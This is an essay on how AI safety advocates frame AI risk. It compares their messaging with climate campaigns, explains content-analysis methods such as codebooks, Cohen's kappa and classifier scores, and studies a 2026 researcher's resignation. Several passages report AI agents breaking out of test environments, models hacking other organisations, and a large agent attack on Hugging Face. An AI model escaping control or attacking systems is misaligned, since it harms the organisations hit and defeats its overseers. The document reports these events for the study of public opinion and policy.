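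Attempts to cut emissions were less successful. The House passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009. Senator John Kerry promoted the Senate's version partly as a national security measure, but it never came to a vote. A recession and the Senate's rules are enough to explain the failure, so it doesn't prove that the security frame was useless, only that the frame and the support of retired generals weren't enough to overcome those obstacles. Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes.

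In December 2009, while legislation was stalled, the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare, which allowed it to regulate them. This seems to be a bigger achievement for health language, but the agency would have had to refer to health or welfare even if no doctor had ever campaigned on the climate. The Clean Air Act requires such a finding before the agency can act, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the law covered these gases.

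Neither frame narrowed the partisan divide. The two most sceptical groups grew from 18 per cent of Americans in a 2008 national survey to 31 per cent in the December 2010 sample, after more than three years of warnings from generals and doctors. The gains inside government were also easy to reverse. Six days after signing the 2017 defence bill, Donald Trump published a national security strategy that no longer listed climate change as a threat. In 2025 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that the department "does not do climate change crap", and the Environmental Protection Agency moved to revoke its endangerment finding.

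### What carries over to AI

The most useful warning for AI safety advocates is that if a good message moves climate attitudes by a few points and donations hardly at all, an AI message that ranks first may still persuade very few people to do anything. Efficacy probably matters for AI messages too. Climate campaigners can point to laws they helped to pass. AI safety advocates have fewer victories to describe, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to protect state AI laws is the kind of example that worked in the Stanford-led trial.

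An agency that accepts a new threat tends to do more of what it already does. When the Pentagon accepted climate change as a threat, its planners protected bases from floods. The renamed AI institutes seem to have responded in a similar way, by testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks.

The security frame is riskier for AI, however. Climate campaigners risked little by alarming the Pentagon, because the military had no reason to want more carbon dioxide. Armed forces do want more AI, so a general who accepts that AI is a matter of national security may conclude that the country should build it faster, as many China hawks have.

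The health frame has a different weakness for AI safety advocates. Its most popular part was the promise of cleaner air and better towns, which people would enjoy even if the climate never changed. Slowing AI offers few such benefits, and AI companies can promise new medicines if nobody slows them down.

In other ways AI safety advocates have an easier task. Emissions come from nearly every car, farm and power station, so climate policy requires changes from almost everyone, and readers in 2009 objected when those changes extended to what they ate. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and a government could regulate them without asking voters to change how they live, though customers might have to wait for better products. But climate campaigners could also single out a few large oil companies, which had the money to fight back for decades, and AI companies have the money to do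 the same.

By the time generals spoke publicly about climate change, scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide continuously since 1958. Campaigners had a solid record to cite, but the public had also had decades to choose sides. The evidence about AI is newer and changes within months. A message that seemed far-fetched in one survey may describe real events by the next, as happened when AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Message tests therefore become outdated faster for AI than they did for climate.

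Opinions about AI are also less settled than opinions about climate change, and Bernauer and McGrath thought framing might still work under that condition. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed the same declaration on AI, which they could hardly have done on climate policy. But people with weak opinions can also be swayed by opponents' messages, and party leaders have begun to supply such messages. In September 2026 Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", the word he had used about climate change for years.

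## How to measure whether a frame has been taken up

A message test shows how people respond to a frame a researcher shows them. To find out whether a frame has spread, researchers have to study what journalists, legislators and officials say unprompted. They mostly use content analysis, sorting a large set of documents by fixed rules and counting the results. The counts are useful only if the rules distinguish adopting a frame from merely talking about it.

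### Four levels of uptake

| Level | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The idea appears, whatever the speaker thinks of it | Donald Trump calls warnings of extinction a "hoax" |
| Endorsement | The speaker treats the idea as true or credible | Representative Jill Tokuda tells a witness that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is an existential threat |
| Justification | The speaker gives the idea as a reason for a particular proposal | Bernie Sanders cites companies' loss of control over AI when he proposes to ban superintelligence |
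| Rule or budget | A law, regulation or spending decision contains the idea | Californian law counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk |

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a remark by Tokuda that committed her to nothing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders went further, with a bill to accompany his warning.

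Parts of one frame can reach different levels of uptake. California wrote much of the advocates' diagnosis into law in 2025 but left out the shutdown requirement from the bill Newsom vetoed. An analyst should therefore score the diagnosis and the remedy separately.

Many studies count only mentions, which is easy but often misleading. Suppose legislators mention extinction in 100 speeches one year and 300 the next, and that 60 of the first group and 90 of the second endorse the idea. Mentions have tripled, but endorsements have risen by only half, because most of the additional speeches reported, doubted or mocked the idea. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, discusses existential risk in order to dispute one of the two main arguments for it, yet a keyword count would treat the paper as evidence that the extinction frame had been taken up.

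Keyword searches can also mislead because words change their meaning. In March 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes it as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. A search for "AI" and "safety" would still find it, along with JD Vance's Paris speech, which dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Abiri notes that Vance also warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon, so the speech is evidence that he took up the security frame while resisting the safety one.

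### Choosing documents and writing a codebook

A researcher who wants to know whether American legislators took up the extinction frame between 2023 and 2026 first has to find the relevant speeches. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) faced a similar problem in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of how politicians talk about AI and jobs. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, used keywords in many languages to pick out 19,411 that might concern AI, and narrowed these to 5,317 about AI and work. They kept the keywords broad because a later step can remove an irrelevant speech but cannot recover one that the search missed.

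A search for extinction keywords would miss many references to extinction. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a LessWrong post that collects statements by members of Congress, quotes Representative Brad Sherman as saying that the last time a more intelligent species appeared, it "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". Sherman was clearly referring to extinction, but he used none of the obvious keywords.

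The researcher also needs to compare the count with a suitable total. In the parliaments Chueri and Törnberg studied, possible AI speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. A frame could therefore have appeared about 60 per cent more often just because politicians were talking more about AI.

Next comes the codebook, a set of written questions that tells coders what to look for. One for the extinction frame might include these, with invented examples:

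| Part of the frame | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Does the speaker treat human extinction from AI as a real possibility? | "These systems could end our species." | "The doomers say we are all going to die." |
| Remedy | Does the speaker propose something because of that danger? | "That is why we need a treaty." | "We need rules on deepfakes." |
| Motive | Does the speaker give listeners a reason to act? | "We may have two years, so call your senator." | "This is an interesting question." |

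Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, used a more detailed version of the same scheme. They divided diagnosis into identifying a problem and assigning blame, and the remedy into solutions, tactics, expressions of solidarity and counterframing.

Most of the effort goes into writing rules for borderline cases. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded reports by American state committees on AI. They counted a statement that personal data might leak as naming a risk, but not the statement that "data privacy is important."

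Coders also need to know how much text to judge at once. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where members raised government secrets typed into chatbots, fake pornography and fears of "destruction". One code for the whole meeting would hide these differences. But a single sentence can be too short, because a speaker may state a view in one sentence and reject it in the next.

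### Coding by hand and checking agreement

Two people then code the same random sample independently, preferably without knowing each speaker's party. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained their coders in five rounds of 150 tweets and settled every disagreement after each round. The coders then worked alone until they had labelled 6,000. Keeping the exact passage behind each code, as *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) did for government AI strategies, also helps sceptical readers check the coding.

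Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 documents endorses the extinction frame:

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Coder A says no | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 documents, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But they would often have agreed even if they had never read the documents. If A said yes at random 28 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, the agreement expected by chance would be:

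(0.28 × 0.27) + (0.72 × 0.73) = 0.076 + 0.526 ≈ 0.60

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

The coders would have agreed on about 60 of the 100 documents by chance, so only agreement beyond that is evidence that the codebook worked. They agreed on about 25 more, out of a possible 40, which gives a kappa of about 0.6. Kappa is 1 if coders agree completely and 0 if they do no better than chance.

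The correction matters most for rare frames. Suppose both coders say yes to only 2 documents, both say no to 88, and each alone says yes to 5 of the remaining 10. Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but kappa falls to about 0.23, because two coders who nearly always say no will agree on most documents by chance. They disagree on 10 of the 12 documents that matter most to the study, those in which at least one coder saw the frame.

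Chueri and Törnberg tested their language model against a human coder on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult. The two agreed 85.8 per cent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. That is almost the same as in the first example, but kappa was higher, at 0.68. "Yes" and "no" answers were more evenly balanced, so chance explained less of the agreement.

The pattern of disagreement can be more useful than the score. The 15 disputed documents split 8 and 7 between the coders, which suggests that the codebook is unclear. If A had said yes to all 15, kappa would have been about the same (0.63), but the obvious explanation would be that A was more lenient.

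Some sociologists object to requiring agreement between coders. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) warn in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that it can force interpretive research into an unsuitable form. Their study combined 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets with 57 interviews, which one of them coded alone. Their objection is a fair defence of research meant to discover which frames exist, but someone who claims that a frame has doubled in frequency still needs to show that a second person would have counted the same things.

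### Scaling up with a model

A set of 1.5 million speeches is too large for people to read, so researchers use their hand-coded sample to train or test software. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained a classifier on four-fifths of their labelled tweets, tested it on the rest and then applied it to 1.85 million. Chueri and Törnberg gave a large language model written instructions, withheld the speaker's party, and compared its answers with 728 human judgements.

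Accuracy is a poor test of such a model for the same reason that raw agreement is a poor test of coders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test documents endorse the extinction frame. A model that always says no would be right 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose another model flags 120 documents, 80 of them correctly. Researchers would report three figures:

- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are correct: 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67
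- Recall, the share of real cases that the model found: 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80
- F1, which combines the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Mendelsohn and colleagues' classifier scored 0.89 for diagnosis, 0.77 for remedies and 0.69 for motives. It scored only 0.47 for counterframing, which their human coders had also found hardest to label, so they dropped that category. This is discouraging for anyone studying how AI risk is framed, because an analyst who cannot detect counterframing will struggle to tell critics of the extinction frame from its supporters.

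A model can also classify one side's text more accurately than the other's. The same researchers' software identified progressive tweets about LGBTQ rights well (0.88) and conservative ones badly (0.41), partly because its training data included few conservative examples. A measured difference between parties or countries may therefore come from the software. Researchers can address this by hand-checking a sample from each group they compare.

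Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial language models score AI policies differently depending on the prompt and the model. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one model to collect the statements of every member of Congress and another to score them, for a few hundred dollars. Its author checked many of the quotations but only some of the scores, so the scores are a rough guide.

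### What the studies have found

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to identify the types of situation described in news coverage of AI, such as warnings. After ChatGPT's release, warnings took up a much larger share of the coverage, and journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without saying what was at risk.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI risks the press covered in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used a language model to summarise 36,793 harms from 31,252 English-language articles and sort them into seven categories. Economic and environmental risks appeared in 45 per cent of South African articles and 25 per cent of Israeli ones. The Australian and British press gave more space to deliberate misuse than the American press did. The sample leaves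 out most articles behind paywalls, and only 17.5 per cent of the links the researchers had selected yielded usable text.

Their most useful result for the study of frames came from reading the articles within a category. Under failures of AI safety, left-wing American outlets wrote about chatbots with "crude guardrails", while right-wing outlets wrote about the end of humankind. Under discrimination, left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, while right-wing outlets reported on an image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Even if both sides had published the same number of articles in such a category, readers could not tell from the counts alone that their diagnoses differed.

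In parliamentary debates about AI and work, speakers favour promoting AI far more often than restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg coded the responses that speakers proposed between January 2023 and April 2026. Promoting and investing in AI made up 55 per cent of them, regulation or restriction 22 per cent, training 21 per cent and compensation for workers 2 per cent. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat to work. Radical-right parties mostly called it an opportunity, although other research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. Warnings about jobs scored best with the American public, but most parties have not taken them up. The study does not measure how often politicians spoke of extinction, because it excluded speeches unrelated to work.

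*What Washington Says About AGI* comes closer to answering that question. It lists 21 members of Congress who took artificial general intelligence seriously, seven of whom worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. It reports no substantial statements on AI from 151 other members. The post dates from January 2026, before AI agents broke out of their test environments.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It identifies three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies building it uphold American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal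 listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

State committees also gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each of 18 committee reports 0 for ignoring a subject, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a real discussion. On government services, the benefits of AI scored 30 out of a possible 36 points and the risks 21. No report mentioned any risk to farming. This scale improves on a simple count, but it measures only the depth of discussion, so a long rebuttal of a risk could score as highly as a long warning.

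Comparing governments is also difficult because they can mention the same danger but treat it as a different kind of problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that a Chinese report classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while Biden's executive order treated them as a weapons risk. Addressing the danger would therefore take censors under the Chinese classification and weapons experts under the American one. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) coded the aims of national strategies separately from the instruments for achieving them, which is a good way to distinguish endorsement from commitment.

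Movements and their audiences also use different parts of a frame. In the tweets that Mendelsohn and colleagues studied, about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights, campaigning organisations were 25 percentage points less likely than the public to offer a diagnosis, but 28 points more likely to offer a remedy and 25 points more likely to call for action. If the debate about AI follows the same pattern, a study that counts only diagnoses will find plenty of agreement with advocates and miss how few people repeat the advocates' proposals.

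### Telling influence from coincidence

A legislator may say what an advocate says because the advocate persuaded them, or because both read the same news. Timing can rule out some claims of influence. Leach presents the belief that AI is unstoppable as an industry idea that senators took up, and quotes an Nvidia executive saying the "genie is already out of the bottle". But Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor two hearings earlier, so he did not get it from that testimony.

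Advocates using a frame before legislators do is not enough to show that legislators took it up from them, because legislators also respond to events. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter demanding hearings with the heads of AI companies, citing recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations. Timing is more persuasive when there is also a stated motive. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to unnamed sources, Jacob Coxon's resignation largely prompted a bipartisan Senate bill. Such sources may know what happened, but they may also prefer a flattering account.

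Distinctive wording is better evidence that a frame has been taken up than a common metaphor is. Many people could think of the genie metaphor on their own, but nobody would independently write the Center for AI Safety's 22-word sentence, which Ursula von der Leyen read to the European Parliament. The threshold of 10^26 operations is similarly distinctive. A slightly different number would have worked as well, so its appearance in Biden's executive order, the chip diffusion rule and Californian law points to a common source. It does not identify that source, since the later drafters may have copied the order.

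Drafting records can settle whether a frame has been taken up. The best evidence would be a draft without a clause, a memo from an advocate proposing it, and a later draft that contains it in the same words. Meeting logs, amendments and lobbying disclosures can supply parts of that sequence. Researchers should look just as hard for memos that officials ignored, or they will find only successes.

The last kind of evidence is a comparison with places where advocates were absent. Suppose a group briefs legislators in one country, and endorsements of its frame rise from 2 to 8 per 1,000 speeches about AI. In a similar country that it never visited, they rise from 2 to 6. The estimated effect of the briefings is then:

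(8 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 2 per 1,000

Two-thirds of the apparent success would have happened anyway, if the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is often doubtful. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties are more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, so an election in one country could change the count even if no one changed their mind.

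Advocates also choose where to promote a frame. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the frame is strongest where its promoters work, as we would expect if they were influential. But the United States also has the leading AI companies and a government that fears China, and either could make the frame popular there without much promotion.

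Campaigners could produce much better evidence themselves. A group that cannot brief every legislator in the same month could randomly choose half to brief first, then compare what the two halves say before briefing the rest. Legislators talk to one another, so some of the message would reach the second half early, and the comparison would probably understate the briefings' effect.

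## Why some frames were believed and others were not

Researchers tested which messages about AI would move the public to act, and warnings of human extinction came last. Yet on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Snow and Benford's account of resonance offers some reasons why a message can fail in one setting and succeed in another.

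### The six factors of resonance

Benford and Snow name three factors that make a frame credible:

- *Consistency.* A movement's claims should agree with one another and with its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which limited its appeal.
- *Fit with events.* The audience needs something in the world to point to. In 1989 Chinese students cited Gorbachev's reforms as a sign that China could reform too. The evidence need not be sound, as long as some people accept it.
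- *The speaker's standing.* Peace groups in the 1980s invited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies.

Three more make it salient, meaning important to the audience:

- *Centrality.* The values in the frame should rank high among those the audience lives by.
- *Closeness to daily experience.* Many Czech women rejected feminism in the 1990s because the communist state had imposed paid work on them, on top of their work at home.
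- *Fit with familiar stories.* Researchers have found this in movements as different as the British campaign against slavery and modern white separatism.

Benford and Snow proposed most of these as hypotheses. They found little research on consistency and no direct test of centrality, and scholars had seldom studied frames that failed.

### Coxon's warning

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

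Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. At least one other Anthropic employee agreed publicly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

The warning was highly credible. Coxon had worked at both companies he accused, and he had acted on his belief by leaving the industry, whereas the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had kept building AI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Nine days after Coxon's posts, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour. PBS News' *As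 AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) used that disclosure to introduce an interview with him.

Its salience was more mixed. Nearly everyone values their own survival, and the rogue machine and the employee who quits to tell the truth are both familiar from films. But hardly anyone has encountered a dangerous AI agent, whereas many parents have watched a teenager talk to a chatbot.

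### What the polls can show

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. A week after Coxon's posts, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a much higher figure. By the end of the month, the figure was 73 per cent in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

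The pollsters asked different questions, so this apparently huge jump may not reflect a change in opinion. Jain asked voters whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked people whether they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

Poll questions asked more than once are a better guide. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53 per cent. Opinion had therefore grown more negative before Coxon resigned and hardly changed afterwards, although the question was about daily life, which he had not mentioned.

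YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent chose one of the two most worried answers. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose between March and June of that year. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. The share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44 per cent. Much of the rise among liberals may have come before Coxon's posts.

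The polls also show that people accepted only part of his message. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

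### Hearings and bills

Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's warning the next day and said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence. His bill would create a government department, so he had probably started work on it before Coxon resigned. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 September that Sanders would bring in Geoffrey Hinton and others to brief senators from both parties. One of the speakers, Ajeya Cotra, had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. That attack was also the background to a Senate investigation of OpenAI, reported the same day in *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026).

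On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo gave much the same diagnosis to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he says that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to superintelligence by automating their own research, and guesses there is about a 50 per cent chance of full automation by the end of 2028. He told the senators that about a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

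Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him while members were considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was, Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

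The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as sponsors of a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Cruz's sponsorship would be surprising, since he had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and a short article in a Pakistani newspaper is weak evidence for it.

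The newsletter article *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) argued that Coxon's posts had mobilized the public. The writer Claire Berlinski disagreed in a note on a repost of the article. She saw only a "minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. She underestimated how many politicians would endorse the warning, but the ban on superintelligence has not become law.

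The audience did not turn out to protest in large numbers either. A photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes "a small group" holding up signs outside City Hall in New York before a council hearing on AI safety. Jain's June poll suggests one reason. In total, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so without ranking AI among their two most important issues. That leaves only about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. Some of the others may have changed their minds since, but people can clearly believe such a warning without acting on it.

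### "Orchestrated"

Opponents attacked Coxon himself more than his claim. Within two days, Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) accused Coxon of denying outside help while a public relations firm was involved.

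The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told a more detailed version in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who already belonged to the movement when he joined the industry, and who chose his moment with help from media-savvy effective altruists. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. He also repeated the report that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, a financial loss that would make a staged stunt less likely.

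These counterframes do not fit together well. In one, large AI companies gain from the panic, and in the other, a movement that distrusts those companies planted a man inside them. But both attack the speaker's standing and consistency, where Coxon was strongest. If he had help and denied it, he is a less reliable witness, though the agents still broke out of their test environments. Hubinger's reply was harder to dismiss as the work of an outside campaign because he still worked at Anthropic.

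The attacks may have worked on Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats. However, conservatives' concern about extinction had been flat since 2023, so party loyalties may have shaped their views long before the public had heard of Coxon.

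### Why this warning spread

The message tests and the view count measured different things. Trippenbach and colleagues showed people short written messages and compared average preferences, and no real person had resigned over any of the messages. A post can spread widely even if most readers dislike it. If one viewer in a thousand shares a post and each share brings 1,100 new viewers, the audience keeps growing even if the other 999 dislike it.

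Like Coxon, Jan Leike was an insider who blamed his employer when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's.

| Possible cause | Leike, May 2024 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's standing | Led alignment work at OpenAI | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Named culprit | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
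| AI agents had recently broken out of tests | No | Yes |
| Colleagues confirmed the warning | Partly: Sam Altman said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do | Yes, with an estimate of the risk of extinction |
| How the warning put it | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |

Standing and a named culprit cannot be enough, because Leike had both and was more senior than Coxon. They may still have been necessary, since nobody knows how the same seven posts would have done if a stranger had written them.

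The escapes are a better candidate, since they gave readers in 2026 a concrete example that readers in 2024 lacked. They also explain the politicians' response better than Coxon does, because members of Congress were demanding hearings about the escapes in August, before he resigned. But the escapes became public weeks before his posts, so they cannot explain why attention surged on that particular night.

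The News International attributes the posts' success to confirmation by colleagues, arguing that Congress had ignored earlier insiders because nobody backed them up. Hubinger replied within hours, while the posts were still spreading, so his reply could have contributed to their success or resulted from it. Hour-by-hour view counts would help settle this. Senators probably cared more about the reply than the public did, since a legislator who repeats an accusation wants to know that it can be defended, but view counts would not confirm that.

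Chance also matters more than people usually acknowledge. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could download unknown songs. Some participants could see what others in their own group had downloaded, and the same song became a hit in one group and a flop in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but much of the rest was luck. Coxon's timing, at least, was lucky. Early on the day he resigned, news had spread that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had made progress on a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, so many people on X were already talking about how powerful AI had become. If Smith is right about the public relations firm, some of what looks like luck may have been planned.

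An experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers could write the same warning in 16 versions, one for each combination of whether the writer is an insider, a company is named, the escapes are mentioned and a colleague agrees. With 200 readers for each version, they could compare 1,600 people who saw each feature with 1,600 who did not. They should then ask readers to do something, such as write to a senator. The existing evidence rules out standing and blame as sufficient causes, but it cannot separate the effects of the escapes, the colleagues, the blunter wording and luck.

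### The frames compared

The same six factors can be applied to the other frames advocates have used. In this table, "Highest uptake" ranges from a mention to endorsement, then justification, and finally a rule or budget.

| Frame | Audience that took it up | Strongest factor | Weakest factor | Highest uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Heads of government | Standing of the signatories | Consistency: executives signed and kept building | Justification: Rishi Sunak quoted the statement when he announced Britain's testing institute |
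| Bioterrorism | Security officials and AI companies | Closeness to the officials' daily work | Fit with events: early trials found little help for attackers | Rule: Joe Biden's executive order, and the companies' own safeguards |
| China | Both parties in Washington | Centrality of national strength | Consistency: Trump allowed chip sales to the rival | Rule: export controls, which hawks wanted for their own reasons |
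| Harm to children and consumers | Parents and state legislators | Closeness to daily experience | Fit with the advocates' main concern, which is loss of control | Rule: chatbot laws in New York and California |
| Extinction | AI researchers, some legislators and, increasingly, the public | Standing of insiders, and since 2026 fit with events | Closeness to daily experience | Justification: the bill to ban superintelligence. California has a rule on loss of control, but for far smaller disasters |

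The three frames that produced rules mattered to people who could already write them. Officials had planned for biological attacks for decades, hawks already wanted to stay ahead of China, and state legislators had heard from bereaved parents. The extinction frame and the comparison with pandemics relied more on impressive speakers, who could get a prime minister to read out a sentence or a senator to introduce a bill, but these frames did not produce rules.

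Five frames are too few to establish a pattern, and it is easy to pick a factor that fits once the result is known. Someone who thought speakers mattered most could say people believed the bioterrorism frame because of Amodei's standing as head of an AI company, and the table would look just as convincing.

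## What framing theory cannot explain

Sociologists, including one of the theory's founders, have complained since the 1990s that framing theory can explain almost any result after the fact. The best tests so far suggest that frames make a difference, but often a modest one. Money, better AI and changes of government can explain much of what AI safety advocates have achieved.

### Reasoning backwards from success

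In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997), Benford wrote that researchers tended to start from a successful mobilisation, look up what the activists had said, and assume that those words caused the success. Resonance cannot explain a movement's success if that success is the only evidence that its frame resonated. Three years later, Benford and Snow admitted that studies of contests between movements and their opponents had shown little beyond the "tautology" that the winners had the more resonant frame.

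The remedy is to measure the frame separately from the result. Ketelaars sorted organisers' claims by content and separately counted how many protesters repeated each one, so a claim could be classed as concrete even if few protesters repeated it. A researcher could do the same for AI by asking coders to rate a hundred AI warnings for credibility and closeness to daily life before anyone looks up how far each one spread.

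Leaving out failures makes the problem worse. Suppose eight of ten winning campaigns named a clear villain. If eight of ten losing campaigns did too, the comparison gives no evidence that naming a villain helped. Benford complained that his field had studied hardly any such negative cases.

Framing theory cannot explain some outcomes of AI safety advocacy. As Frazier observes, the 2023 pause letter did nothing to slow AI, although its frame was more complete than that of the 22-word statement on extinction. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the letter asked companies to stop work.

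### Frames as things that leaders choose

Benford also objected that researchers collected frames as if they were objects. He listed dozens from the literature, including the "killer drunk", "wild boys" and "feuding neighbors" frames, and concluded that the word "frame" had become a cliché. Labels like these do not show how people arrived at an interpretation or who argued against it.

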